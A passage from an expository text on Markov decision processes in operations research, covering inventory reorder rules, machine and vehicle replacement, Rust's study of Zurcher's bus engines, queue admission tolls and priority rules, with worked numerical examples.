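The right-hand side is the height at $x+a$ of the straight line through the curve's points at $x-b$ and $x$. A convex curve never falls below this line at $x+a$, but a K-convex curve may fall below it by up to $K$. In the shop, the relative costs of starting with zero, one and two units are 0, −1.40 and −4.00. The line through the first two reaches −2.80 at two units, so the actual cost is 1.20 below the line, within the allowance of $K = 4$.

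Let $C(y)$ be the expected present and future cost of having $y$ units on the shelf after any delivery, leaving out the delivery charge $K$. Suppose $C$ is K-convex and has its lowest point at $S$. With $x$ units in stock, ordering is worthwhile when $C(x)$ is more than $K+C(S)$. Let $s$ be the stock at which the two are equal, so that ordering is worthwhile below it. Suppose ordering were also worthwhile at some stock $x$ between $s$ and $S$. Then $C(x)$ would be higher than $C(s)$, so the line through those two points on the curve would slope upwards and be above $K+C(S)$ when it reached $S$. The curve at $S$ would then lie more than $K$ below the line, which contradicts K-convexity. A similar argument shows that ordering is never worthwhile above $S$. The manager should therefore order when the stock is below $s$ and wait otherwise.

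The rest of the proof is Bellman's backward calculation. If the cost function for next week is K-convex, it stays K-convex when we average it over demand, add this week's holding and shortage costs, and give the manager the option to order. The cost function is therefore K-convex in every week, from the last back to the first, so the two-mark rule is best in every week, though the marks may differ from week to week.

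In *The (S,s) policy is an optimal trading strategy* (2007), the economists George Hall and John Rust extended the result to a merchant who buys at a fluctuating wholesale price. Their merchant maximizes profit, so the proof uses K-concavity instead of K-convexity. Scarf found an important error in an earlier draft and suggested the argument that repaired the proof. The result requires that the merchant not expect to lose money by selling a unit today and replacing it tomorrow. Hall and Rust also warn that the result is fragile. For instance, an $(S,s)$ rule is unlikely to remain optimal if the supplier gives large quantity discounts.

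### Nine thousand steel products

Formal reorder rules spread well beyond the military. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon said there was "some agreement" that they had significantly reduced the average inventories of American firms. Rust quotes this remark at the start of his survey, *Has dynamic programming improved decision making* (2018), but he found few confirmed cases of firms using dynamic programming. One of his examples is a steel wholesaler that he and Hall had studied for about twenty years.

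The firm buys steel in bulk, stores it and sells it in smaller quantities at a markup. It carries about 9,000 products. The state for each product consists mainly of two variables, the stock and the current wholesale price, so a single model of the whole firm would have 18,000 variables. With only ten levels for each variable, the number of states would have 18,001 digits. Hall and Rust instead solved a separate problem for each product, which with ten levels per variable would give 900,000 states in total.

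The split is valid only if the products don't compete for anything. If the yard were full, buying one kind of plate would leave less room for another, and if cash were short, one purchase could rule out the next. Rust judged that neither limit applied at this firm. Most shops would find that harder to claim, and the problem of the warehouse with twenty products could be split in the same way only if its shelves were never full.

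A rule with constant marks doesn't fit the firm's records. If $S$ were constant, the stock would return to the same level after every order, but Hall and Rust (1999), in *An Empirical Model of Inventory Investment by Durable Commodity Intermediaries*, found that the level after an order varied widely. The firm was also out of one product for 24 of the 434 business days they examined. In their model, both marks fall as the wholesale price rises, so the firm should stock up when steel is cheap, then order little and let its stock run down while steel is expensive.

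Stocking up when the price is low makes sense only if the price tends to return to some normal level. If every price change were permanent on average, a low price today would give no reason to expect a higher one later. Hall and Rust (2002), in *Econometric Methods for Endogenously Sampled Time Series*, considered a model with such permanent changes and found that it implied frequent small or medium orders around a fixed target, whereas the firm's records show large swings in stock.

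They also compared the general manager's purchases of two products over four and a half years with what their model would have bought.

| Product | Manager's profit | Model's profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 2 | $583,264 | $654,647 | 12 percent |
| Product 4 | $670,655 | $875,695 | 31 percent |

The model earned no more than the manager did from markups. Its advantage came from buying more steel before the price went up. Rust's later survey puts that advantage at 12 to 29 percent for several products and concludes that the firm was buying badly, although Hall and Rust had described its purchases as close to optimal in 1999.

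Sears tried Howard's policy on real customers, but the steel firm never tried this rule, so the extra profit is hypothetical. The firm recorded the wholesale price only on days when it bought, so Hall and Rust simulated the prices on all other days. They also estimated the usual price of steel, and how quickly the price returns to it, from the same years in which they tested the rule. The manager had to buy in 1997 without knowing how prices would move in the following years. The price of product 4 fell from about 20 cents a pound in 1997 to about 12 cents in 2002, and Hall and Rust write that nobody they spoke to had expected such a fall. Their model couldn't reproduce the fall and failed its statistical tests, which could mean that the manager chose badly or that the model described his market badly.

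About a quarter of the model's profit on product 4, and more than a third of each of the other three profit figures, isn't money either. It comes from a benefit of having steel on hand, which Hall and Rust had to include to explain why the firm kept so much. In the model, this benefit outweighs the cost of storage. The benefit is plausible, since the firm's main service is quick delivery. But they inferred its size largely from the manager's purchases, so if he was buying badly, the estimate could be wrong.

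The study probably gives stronger support for a smaller change, which is to show the firm's sales staff what each piece of steel is worth now. The firm's computer showed them what it had cost to buy, but they needed its current value to set a good price. The value function provides that figure. When the firm has too much of a product, one more unit is worth less than the wholesale price, and when stock is near the reorder mark, it can be worth far more. According to Rust, the firm acknowledged that it was probably losing significant profits because it couldn't give its staff this information.

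### What the manager still has to supply

Some of the numbers are easy to check with the manager. Hall and Rust's model put the fixed cost of an order at $39 for one product and $60 for the other. They then asked the general manager, who said $50, mostly for the time he and his assistant spent on paperwork.

Puterman and Chan say the cost of running short is the hardest to determine, because it includes intangibles such as lost goodwill. A customer who finds the shelf empty may never come back, and the shop's records may not show that she came.

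The analyst can at least work out how much the cost of a lost sale affects the best policy. In the shop, ordering two units when the shelf is empty is best as long as a lost sale costs between about 2.80 and 15. Below that range the shop should stop stocking the product, and above it the manager should top up every week. She therefore doesn't need to know whether a lost sale costs 6 or 10. But if some customers come for this product and then fill a basket with other goods, she may well think that a lost sale costs more than 15.

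Puterman and Chan suggest that the manager could instead name a service level, such as filling 95 percent of orders from stock, and have the analyst find the cheapest policy that meets it. In the shop, ordering only when the shelf is empty serves 90 percent of demand, and topping up every week serves all of it. The cheapest policy that reaches 95 percent is to order whenever the shelf is empty and, when one unit is left, to top up with probability 5/9. This costs 3.25 a week, excluding the cost of lost sales. A mixture of the two policies is best only if a lost sale costs exactly 15, so the manager's 95 percent target implicitly sets that cost.

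The manager also has to deal with weeks that the model doesn't cover. Suppose she has one unit left and has just sent out leaflets that are sure to bring in two buyers. Under the policy, she would wait and lose a sale, which costs 8, while a delivery would cost 4. The analyst could add "promotion this week" to the state, but would then need records of enough promotions to estimate demand during them. For a rare event, such as a rival shop closing for repairs, there may be no records.

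In the applications Rust describes, firms use the program to assist their staff, who can override it when they disagree with its recommendation. Researchers have studied in experiments whether managers' overrides improve on the program's orders. An override is easiest to justify when the manager knows something that the state leaves out, as she does with the leaflets.

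## Deciding when to replace a machine

The manager of an aging machine can run it for another week or replace it. If she replaces it too early, she throws away working life she has paid for. If she waits too long, it may break down and cost her more than a planned replacement. Bellman (1955), in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, applied his functional equation to the problem and credited an earlier monograph by the economist Armen Alchian. The problem is now a standard teaching example, and Hillier and Lieberman open their textbook's chapter on Markov decision processes with a machine that deteriorates under heavy use.

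### One machine, three conditions

Suppose a machine starts each week good, worn or failed.

| Condition | Action | Reward this week | Condition next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 10 | worn with probability 0.2, otherwise good |
| worn | keep | 9 | failed with probability 0.25, otherwise worn |
| worn | replace | −4 | good |
| failed | replace | −20 | good |

The manager has a real choice only when the machine is worn. If she considered only this week's reward, she would keep it, because keeping it yields 9 and replacing it yields −4.

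Over the long run she earns more by replacing the machine once it is worn. A good machine lasts five weeks on average and earns 50 in that time. If she then spends a week replacing it at a cost of 4, she earns 46 every six weeks, or 7.67 a week. If she runs it to failure, she gets the same 50, then 36 from an average of four worn weeks, then a week that costs 20. She earns 66 every ten weeks, or 6.60 a week.

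Howard's improvement step gives the same answer and shows when it would change. Suppose the manager's policy is to replace worn machines. A failed machine is then worth 16 less to her than a worn one, because she replaces either immediately and only the bill differs. Keeping a worn machine for one more week earns 9, which is 1.33 above her average, but risks losing 16. This is worthwhile only if the weekly failure probability is below 1.33/16, or about 8.3 percent.

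With only two policies to compare, any method quickly finds the better one, so the estimate of the failure probability matters more than the algorithm. As with the toymaker's research, a short record may not be enough to show which policy is better. Four failures in 40 weeks of running a worn machine give an estimate of 10 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

A mistake close to the switching point costs little. If the true probability of failure is 5 percent, running to failure earns 8.08 a week, 0.41 more than replacing worn machines. But a manager who replaces every worn machine is unlikely to discover the mistake, because she collects no more records of how worn machines fail. The same lack of data hampers programs that learn maintenance rules from experience. A manager who wrongly runs her machines to failure sees the breakdowns and can correct her estimate.

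### Why a single mark is usually enough

Most machines have more than two working conditions, so an analyst might grade wear from 0 for a new machine to 100. If it is best to replace the machine at 50, it is also best to replace it at any higher level, provided two assumptions hold. First, the machine must not earn more as it wears. Second, for any given level of wear, a more worn machine must be at least as likely as a less worn one to be past that level next week.

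The proof uses Bellman's backward calculation. Let $V_n(x)$ be the best expected total from a machine with wear $x$ when $n$ weeks remain, and let $K$ be the cost of a replacement. Leaving out discounting,

$$V_n(x)=\max\Big\{\,r(x)+\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,V_{n-1}(y),\;\;-K+V_{n-1}(0)\Big\}$$

The first term in the braces is the value of keeping the machine, and the second is the value of replacing it. The second term does not depend on the wear $x$, because the manager gets the same new machine whatever the state of the old one.

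With one week left, the value of keeping the machine is $r(x)$, which never rises with wear. The value of replacing it is the same at every level of wear, so the manager should keep the machine up to some level of wear and replace it beyond that. The larger of these two values also never rises with wear. With two weeks left, a more worn machine earns no more now and is more likely to end the week at a level of wear where the future is worth less, so the value of keeping it again never rises with wear. The same step works for any number of weeks. An extra charge for failure, like the 16 in the example, only lowers the value of keeping the machine at the highest level of wear, so the argument still holds.

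The statistician Cyrus Derman established conditions of this kind in the early 1960s, and operations researchers call the resulting rule a control limit. The second condition fails for machines prone to early faults, because a machine that has survived its first month may be more reliable than a new one.

### Cars, failure limits and inspections

A car owner in Howard's 1960 book must decide when to trade in his car and what to buy instead. *Dynamic Programming Examples*, from Operations Research Models and Methods, gives a version in which time runs in quarters over ten years and the state is the car's age, from one to 40 quarters. The owner can keep the car or exchange it for one of any age, so he has 41 actions in each state and more than $10^{64}$ policies. The best policy is to buy a three-year-old car, keep it until it is about six and a half, and exchange it for another three-year-old,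 so that earlier owners bear the loss of value in a car's first years.

The control-limit argument doesn't fully cover this problem. The price the owner gets for his old car depends on its age, so the value of replacing it is no longer constant, and the curves for keeping and replacing could cross more than once. For example, someone who wins a new car in a raffle might do best to exchange it immediately for a three-year-old car, while the new car's price is still high.

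In a 1963 paper in *Management Science*, Derman also considered managers who want to limit failures for reasons other than cost, and looked for the best replacement policy under bounds on the probability of failure. Suppose the worn machine fails with probability 0.05 a week. The most profitable policy is then to run it until it fails, which happens once every 26 weeks on average. If the manager will accept at most one failure every 52 weeks on average, she can add this limit to Manne's linear program. The solution is to replace a worn machine with probability 0.18 each week, which earns 7.87 instead of 8.08.

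Morton Klein, an operations researcher at Columbia University, studied machines whose condition the manager learns only by inspecting them, so she has to decide when to inspect as well as when to replace. In the example, suppose she can see neither the wear nor the small drop in earnings. Without inspections, her best policy is to replace any machine that has run for 12 weeks without failing. This earns about 6.63 a week, hardly more than running each machine until it fails. With weekly inspections she would earn 7.67 before paying for them, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than about 1.04. Less frequent inspections might do better still.

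### Arizona's roads

Roads wear out much as machines do, and different stretches are in different conditions at any time. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system that set maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network.

*20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996) describes how the system works. A Markov process models how traffic and weather damage the pavement and how much the pavement improves at various levels of funding. A linear program then finds the cheapest way to maintain the whole network at specified standards. The unknowns in Manne's program for a single toymaker were shares of time. For a road network, they can be shares of miles, so a standard becomes a constraint, such as a maximum share of the network in poor condition. The department therefore has to decide how many miles of road in poor condition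 it will accept, but it doesn't have to put a price on drivers' discomfort.

Golabi and colleagues reported that the system saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, its first year. This was almost a third of the state's budget for preserving its roads. They forecast that it would save another $101 million over the next four years.

The first figure depends on an estimate of what the department would have spent without the system, and there was no control case to check it against. One year is also a short time for a road. A department that simply postponed its resurfacing would also save money in the first year, but its pavement would be worse later. Only measurements of the roads several years later could show whether the savings came from a better policy or from delayed work. The department was still optimizing its whole network this way when Wang and Zaniewski wrote. Alaska adopted a similar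 system, also with Kulkarni's involvement. According to Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni's *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, committees of engineers and managers there use its recommendations to help define repair projects.

### Keeping rental cars longer

Rust and another economist, Sungjin Cho, studied a car rental company that was already very profitable. It charged the same price for a car whatever its age, and it sold its cars after about three years. Cho and Rust (2008) calculated that it should keep them for about five years, or 90,000 miles instead of 45,000. The company tried part of this advice, with a comparison group.

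Most of the gain from keeping rental cars longer comes from spreading the purchase price over more days. *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (Cho and Rust, 2010) describes a luxury car that costs $23,389 new and sells for $12,014 after 2.7 years, a loss of $11.54 a day. If the company keeps the car for five years, the loss falls to $6.84 a day. The company took in $34.81 a day from each such car, so keeping cars longer would raise profits unless customers' reluctance to rent older ones cut revenue by more than 13 percent. The model predicted that profits would rise by 18 percent for the luxury car, 37 percent for a compact and 139 percent for a recreational vehicle.

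The company's records contain little evidence about when a car has been kept too long. Maintenance costs did not rise with mileage over the range that the company's cars had covered, and if costs stay flat and customers don't mind old cars, the best policy is never to replace a car. So Cho and Rust assumed that after 130,000 kilometers, maintenance costs rise and customers' tolerance for old cars falls, both sharply. By 265,000 kilometers, the assumed maintenance cost is about five times as high and the rental price is half as high. Nearly all the replacements the model recommends fall in this range, so the case for keeping cars longer than 2.7 years is stronger than the case for selling them at five.

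The company's executive was more worried about revenue, because cheaper old cars might draw customers away from new ones at full price. The company had once offered 20 percent off cars more than two years old, but stopped because too many customers chose them. It kept no records, so nobody knows whether revenue rose or fell. From January to May 2007, it tried again with a nominal 40 percent discount at four small rural locations. Many customers already got 30 percent off as frequent renters, so the offer gave them only another 10 percentage points. Older cars ended up 13 percent cheaper per day than newer ones.

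| Four locations with the discount | January–May 2006 | January–May 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for cars under two years old | 1,858 | 1,658 |
| Contracts for cars over two years old | 171 | 823 |
| Revenue from cars under two years old | $239,304 | $202,060 |
| Revenue from cars over two years old | $22,248 | $91,933 |

Total revenue at these locations rose by 12.4 percent over the year before. At six similar locations without the discount, it rose by 7.5 percent. The discount can therefore be credited with about 5 points of the increase, or roughly $12,800 over the five months.

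This is modest evidence, since the company picked the locations itself and ran the experiment in the low season, and one busy site out of four could produce a gap of that size. It answers the executive's worry, because the discount would have had to cut revenue substantially to cancel the savings on replacement. But the experiment did not test a five-year holding period or cars with 200,000 kilometers on them, since the older cars that customers rented were about two and a half years old on average.

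The results also contradicted the model's assumption that customers would use the cars in the same way after prices changed. Customers rented older cars for longer and newer ones for less time. When Cho and Rust solved the model again with the new pattern, the best time to replace a car barely changed.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, decided each month which buses should get a new or rebuilt engine, with no analyst to advise him. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used an MDP to describe Zurcher's decisions. Rust looked for costs that would make those decisions the best policy, whereas an operations researcher starts with the costs and derives the best policy. He called this the "inverse" problem. Many economists have since used MDPs to describe other people's decisions.

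Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust modeled the 104 newest, for which he had 8,156 monthly observations. The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. From a simple version of the model, Rust derived a single mileage at which Zurcher should replace every engine. This version is inconsistent with the records, because Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

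Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things that the records left out. A component might have failed, a driver might have reported that the bus was running well, or the service bays might have been full. Rust added these influences to the state as random amounts that Zurcher saw and he did not. Under his assumptions about their distribution, the probability that Zurcher replaces an engine with mileage $x$ is

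$$P(\text{replace}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,v_{\text{keep}}(x)-v_{\text{replace}}}}$$

Here $v_{\text{keep}}(x)$ and $v_{\text{replace}}$ are the values of the two actions, including their effects on future months but excluding the random amounts. The control limit becomes a probability of replacement that rises gradually with mileage.

To estimate the costs, the computer starts with trial values for the cost of a replacement and for how fast maintenance costs rise with mileage. It solves the MDP for those values, with mileage divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. It then calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be if the values were correct, adjusts them, and repeats until no adjustment makes the decisions more probable. Each solution took about a minute on an IBM PC.

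For the newer buses, Rust estimated that Zurcher expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. At that rate, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost $225 a month more to maintain than one with a fresh engine. For an older group, bought in 1975, the figure was $1.70. The difference would explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, although each replacement cost about 25 percent more. But Rust had inferred the maintenance costs from the same replacement decisions he used them to explain, and he had no records of actual operating costs or breakdowns to check them against.

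Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. A myopic manager, with a discount factor of zero, would replace an engine only when this month's operating cost exceeded the price of replacing it. Rust compared this model with one that had a discount factor of 0.9999 a month, and the forward-looking model fitted better. The p-value, which is the chance of an advantage this large if Zurcher were myopic, was 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older group. Combining the groups gives a much smaller p-value, but Rust's tests indicate that the groups are too different to combine.

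The advantage also shrinks as the model allows more kinds of cost curve, and disappears when it allows any curve. Zurcher's decisions alone therefore can't show that he looked ahead. Stronger evidence that he did is that the myopic model can explain his behavior only with implausible costs. Converted into dollars in the same way, its estimates imply that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

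Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the calculations and resolved some discrepancies in how Rust's data were processed. The estimates changed modestly and the p-values hardly at all. The problem is still a common test for new methods. *Bus engine replacement* (2026), a page about the econirl software, applies several of them to simulated buses with known costs to see which ones recover those costs.

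Rust's method also assumes that, once the mileage is known, what Zurcher sees one month has no bearing on what he sees the next. But an engine that sounds rough in March will probably still sound rough in April, and Rust's test rejected the assumption for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 group. The model also leaves out an alternative the company used, moving older buses to charter work and quieter routes so that they wore out more slowly.

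Few buses had gone beyond 300,000 miles without a new engine, and cost curves that fitted the records equally well gave very different chances of replacement at higher mileages. Rust therefore asked Zurcher, who picked the curves on which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 percent after 350,000 miles. Zurcher explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage, and that an engine that has had many parts replaced is unlikely to fall apart suddenly.

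Zurcher's choice helped Rust describe him more accurately, but it couldn't show whether he was replacing engines at the right time. To advise him, an analyst would have needed the repair bills and the breakdown records.

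## Deciding whom to admit to a queue and how fast to serve

A queue forms when customers arrive faster than the servers can serve them. The manager can turn some customers away, pay for faster service, or decide which kind of customer goes first. Each of these choices affects how long later customers wait, so an analyst can treat the queue as a Markov decision process, usually with the number of customers present as the state.

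Researchers applied MDPs to queues later than to stocks and machines. Stidham (2001), in *Applied Probability in Operations Research*, recalls that in the mid-1960s queueing theory usually meant formulas for the length of a queue under fixed rules, and that people often declared the subject dead. *An Overview for Markov Decision Processes in Queues and Networks* (2019) dates the first work on controlling queues with MDPs to 1967.

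### Customers who decide for themselves

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, considered a station with one server. Customers arrive at random, look at the line, and either join it or leave. All customers value the service equally and bear the same cost for each hour they spend waiting or being served.

Suppose arrivals and services both average one an hour, service is worth 5.5 to a customer, and each hour at the station costs her 1. A customer who finds four people ahead of her expects to spend five hours at the station and gain 0.5, so she joins. With five ahead, she would expect to lose 0.5, so she leaves. The station therefore never holds more than five people.

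Naor compared this limit with the one that gives customers the largest total gain. When arrivals and services are equally frequent, a station that admits up to $n$ people is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to $n$. It is full for a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the time and holds $n/2$ people on average, so the total gain per hour is

$$5.5\,\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{2}$$

| Most people allowed at the station | Share of arrivals who join | Average hours at the station | Total gain per hour |
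|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2.5 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 3 | 2.08 |

The best limit is two. Fewer customers get served than when they decide for themselves, but those who are served gain 4 each on average instead of 2.5.

The customers' own limit of 5 doesn't depend on how often people arrive. Naor thought this alone cast serious doubt on it, since a person who joins a busy queue delays more people than one who joins a quiet one. For these figures, his results give a best limit of 5 if a customer arrives every ten hours on average, 3 if one arrives every two hours, and 1 if four arrive every hour.

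### Turning random moments into steps

Naor thought it obvious that any reasonable policy would be a limit of this kind. An analyst can check this with the Bellman equation, but the equation works in steps, while a queue changes at irregular moments. The next event comes after an hour on average when the station is empty, and after half an hour when it is busy, because then either an arrival or a departure can come next.

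van der Wal (2010), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, gives a small example of what goes wrong if the analyst counts all these intervals as equal. One action earns 3 and takes three hours, and another earns 2 and takes one hour. Counted by the step, earning 3 looks better, although it brings in only 1 an hour and the alternative brings in 2.

Lippman (1975), in *Applying a New Device in the Optimization of Exponential Queuing Systems*, solved this problem by also ending steps at dummy events, where nothing changes, so that steps have the same average length in every state. Operations researchers now call this method uniformization. In Naor's queue, for example, a step can end at each tick of a clock that ticks at random, twice an hour on average. Each tick is equally likely to be an arrival or a completed service. If the station is empty, a service tick is a dummy event because there is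 nobody to serve.

This works because Naor assumed exponential times, for which the chance of an event in the next minute doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the manager can vary the speed of service, the analyst sets the clock for the highest speed, and at lower speeds more of the ticks pass without an event. Van der Wal shows that the average reward per hour stays the same.

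With $i$ people present, a step of half an hour costs them $i/2$ on average. The gain equation is therefore

$$g+h(i)=-\frac{i}{2}+\frac12\max\{\,5.5+h(i+1),\;h(i)\,\}+\frac12\,h(i-1)$$

where $h(-1)$ stands for $h(0)$. The two terms in the braces are the values of admitting and refusing an arrival.

Howard's method can now test the limit of two. The gain is 1.33 per step, or 2.67 an hour. With an empty station set to zero, the relative values for one, two and three people are −2.83, −7.50 and −13.17. Admitting a customer lowers the relative value by 2.83 when the station is empty and by 4.67 when one person is present, both less than the 5.5 she gains from service. With two present the drop is 5.67, and it grows with more people, so the station should refuse her in all these cases, and no other policy does better than the limit of two.

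Customers choose badly for the group because they count only their own share of the 5.67. The customer who finds two people ahead would bear 3 of it herself, through three hours at the station, and still gain 2.5 on balance. The other 2.67 falls on later arrivals who either wait longer or find the station full.

Van der Wal proves in general that the best policy is a limit on the length of the line, using the same backward calculation as the proofs for stock and machines. If each additional person in the line adds at least as much to future costs as the one before, and it is best to refuse a customer at one length, it is also best to refuse one at any greater length. Each step of the calculation preserves this pattern in the costs. Admitting a customer carries no fixed charge, so the proof doesn't need Scarf's K-convexity. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process*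 extends the result to stations where the times between arrivals need not be exponential.

### Tolls, rules and the right to impose them

Naor described two ways to lower the limit from five to two. The manager can forbid people to join when two are present, or she can charge a toll. With these figures, any toll above 2.5 and up to 3.5 works. At a toll of 3, a customer who joins gains 0.5 if one person is ahead and loses 0.5 if two are.

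The toll raises the total gain to 2.67 an hour but leaves the customers worse off. Two customers in every three hours pay 3 each, or 2 an hour in total, which leaves them 0.67 an hour, compared with 2.08 without any control. Even the lowest toll that works leaves them only about 1. They benefit only if the money comes back to them. In arguing for the toll, Naor assumes that someone can redistribute the money or spend it on something socially useful.

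A rule takes no money from anyone, but it excludes people who would gain by joining. Naor warned that the manager would have to explain it very carefully, since it seems to contradict "common sense". The manager could point out that a customer who doesn't yet know how long the queue will be can expect to gain 2.67 under the rule and 2.08 without it. This argument depends on Naor's assumption that service is worth the same to everyone. A customer to whom it is worth 50 would be turned away with the rest under the rule, but could join by paying a toll.

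Whoever sets the toll may have other aims. A collector who keeps the money would charge 3.5 here, which happens to produce the best limit. But if service were worth 4.5, he would still charge 3.5, and people would join only when the station was empty. The total gain would be 1.75 an hour, compared with 2 under a limit of two. Naor showed that such a collector never sets a limit above the best one and often sets it too low. A firm that earns a small fixed fee per customer instead wants customers to keep joining for as long as they are willing, because it loses nothing when they wait.

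*Regulating an Observable M/M/1 Queue* (Haviv, 2015) reviews ways to get selfish customers to the best limit and proposes new ones without payments. One possible arrangement is to serve the newest arrival first, even if that interrupts someone else's service. The person at the back would then delay nobody by staying, so she alone would bear the burden of staying. Someone would still need the authority to impose that order, and people who had waited longest would probably object.

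### How fast to serve

Puterman and Chan model the choice of service speed as an MDP in which the manager chooses the probability that the current job will be finished in the next period. A higher probability costs more, and so does a longer queue. They avoid uniformization by making the periods so short that two events in the same period are very unlikely.

The relative values from Naor's queue show the value of faster service. Under the limit of two, completing a service is worth 2.83 if the customer is alone and 4.67 if another is waiting. Suppose a helper who charges 4 an hour would double the speed, which adds one service an hour on average. That extra service is worth more than the helper's charge only when two customers are present, so the manager should call the helper only then. This raises the total gain from 2.67 to 2.80 an hour.

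With the helper available, the station should also admit more people. The best policy is to call him whenever at least two customers are present and to admit more until there are four, which yields 2.91 an hour. An analyst who chose the admission limit before the service speed would have kept the old limit and missed part of the gain.

*A survey of Markov decision models for control of networks of queues* (Stidham and Weber, 1993) describes similar results for several stations in a row, such as a production line. When service times are exponential and each station's holding cost is convex in the number of jobs there, the best speed at a station never falls as jobs build up at that station or earlier in the line, and never rises as they build up later. If the cost per unit of speed is lowest at full speed, each station should run at full speed or stop. Stidham and Weber see this as support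 for kanban, a factory practice in which a station works only when later stations need more parts.

### Which class to serve first

Suppose a repair shop has two kinds of jobs. A large job takes an hour on average, and each hour of delay costs its owner $3. A small job takes 20 minutes on average, and each hour of delay costs its owner $2. If one of each is waiting and the shop does the large job first, the small one waits an extra hour, which costs $2. If the shop does the small job first, the large one waits an extra 20 minutes, which costs $1. The shop should therefore do the small job first, even though an hour of delay costs its owner less.

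In general, let $c$ be the cost of delaying a job by an hour and $\mu$ the number of jobs of its class that the server can finish in an hour. Serving class 1 before class 2 costs $c_2/\mu_1$, and serving class 2 first costs $c_1/\mu_2$, so class 1 should go first if $c_1\mu_1>c_2\mu_2$. Under this $c\mu$ rule, the server always takes a job from the waiting class with the largest $c\mu$. The value of $c\mu$ is 3 for the large jobs and 6 for the small ones.

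Stidham and Weber state the standard conditions. One server finishes each job before starting another. Jobs of each class arrive independently and at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and service times can have any distribution. The cost of delay is proportional to time, and the aim is to minimize the long-run average cost. The rule does not depend on arrival rates, so the shop can use it without forecasting demand.

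Researchers have extended the rule to other cases. In 1985, John Baras and his colleagues published two papers on servers who can interrupt a job, one with a title calling the rule "often optimal" and the other with a title calling it "always optimal". The Russian mathematician G. P. Klimov had already studied jobs that may return as a different class after service. He found that a fixed ranking of the classes is still best, although the scores are harder to compute.

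The rule depends on the cost of delay being proportional to the time waited. If a patient can safely wait an hour but is in danger after two, no single number $c$ describes the cost of her delay, and a ranking that ignores how long she has already waited could endanger her. The rule can also fail when jobs go on to another server. Stidham and Weber discuss a line of stations in which some jobs leave after the first station, others continue, and every service takes equally long. With two stations, the first should serve the jobs that can leave as long as the second has at least two jobs. When the second has fewer, it may be better to send it more work so that it doesn't stand idle.

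### What theory established for larger systems

When there are several queues, the manager may also have to choose where to send each customer. If the servers are identical, sending her to the shortest queue is often best, though not for every distribution of service times. If a fast server and a slow one share a single queue, the slow one should start work only when the queue passes a certain length. When Stidham and Weber wrote their survey, nobody had extended this second result to more than two servers.

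Bellman's curse of dimensionality applies to queues too. Stidham and Weber considered communication networks of realistic size generally too hard to solve exactly, and hoped that the best policies for small networks would suggest good rules for large ones. They describe a method by K. R. Krishnan that starts with a policy of dividing customers among the queues in fixed proportions and applies Howard's improvement step to it once. The method performed very well in numerical tests. Other researchers later used learning programs for systems too large to solve, such as a bank of elevators answering calls.

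Stidham and Weber name data networks, factories and road traffic as possible uses, but their evidence consists of proofs and numerical experiments. Arizona's highway department adopted a computed policy for its roads and measured the result, and they report no operator of a queue who did the same. *Markov decision processes in practice* has parts on healthcare and communications, so analysts have modeled such systems, but modeling a hospital's decisions doesn't mean the hospital adopted the resulting policy. The evidence for practical benefits is therefore weaker for queues than for roads or catalogs.

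### Why the shape mattered more than the numbers

Naor admitted that his assumptions were gross simplifications. Real customers differ in how much they value service and time, and real service times are rarely exponential. He argued that his qualitative conclusions would hold under more realistic assumptions, although the exact limit would be harder to calculate. He made an exception for services whose value depends on how many other people are using them, where the right policy may be to pay customers to join.

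A model with unrealistic assumptions can still predict accurately. Stidham reports that Leonard Kleinrock, who applied queueing theory to computers, found that a model with exponential times fitted data from real computer systems surprisingly well. However, that model was used to predict queue lengths, not to choose a policy.

As with the cost of a lost sale in the shop, a rough estimate of the value of service is often enough. In Naor's queue, a limit of two is best for any value between 3 and 6, and a manager who sets the limit at three when service is worth 5.5 loses less than 2 percent of the total gain.

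Knowing the shape of the best policy also makes it easier to calculate. A station with room for twenty people has more than a million policies for admitting or refusing arrivals, but only 21 of them are limits on the number of people inside. An analyst can try each limit in a simulation, even if the service times don't fit any convenient formula.

Van der Wal adds that people can easily apply a simple rule, and warns that if the decisions don't make sense to them, they will use their own judgment to "improve" the policy. A clerk can remember to stop admitting people when two are present, but a policy that admitted the third customer and refused the second would look like a mistake.

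This last advantage matters less when a machine carries out the policy. Stidham and Weber observed that computer-controlled factories and digital switches had made sophisticated rules practical for the first time. A switch can look up a different action for each of thousands of states, whether or not those actions seem sensible to a person. The analyst still has to find the policy, and when a network is too large to solve, she may have only the policy's shape to guide her.

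## Handing the policy to a manager

Sears used Howard's table to decide how to mail its catalogs, and Arizona's highway department used a computed policy to plan road repairs, but cases like these are hard to find. An analyst who has solved a Markov decision process still has to persuade someone to use the policy, and that person usually has her own experience and will be held responsible for the results.

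### Counting real applications

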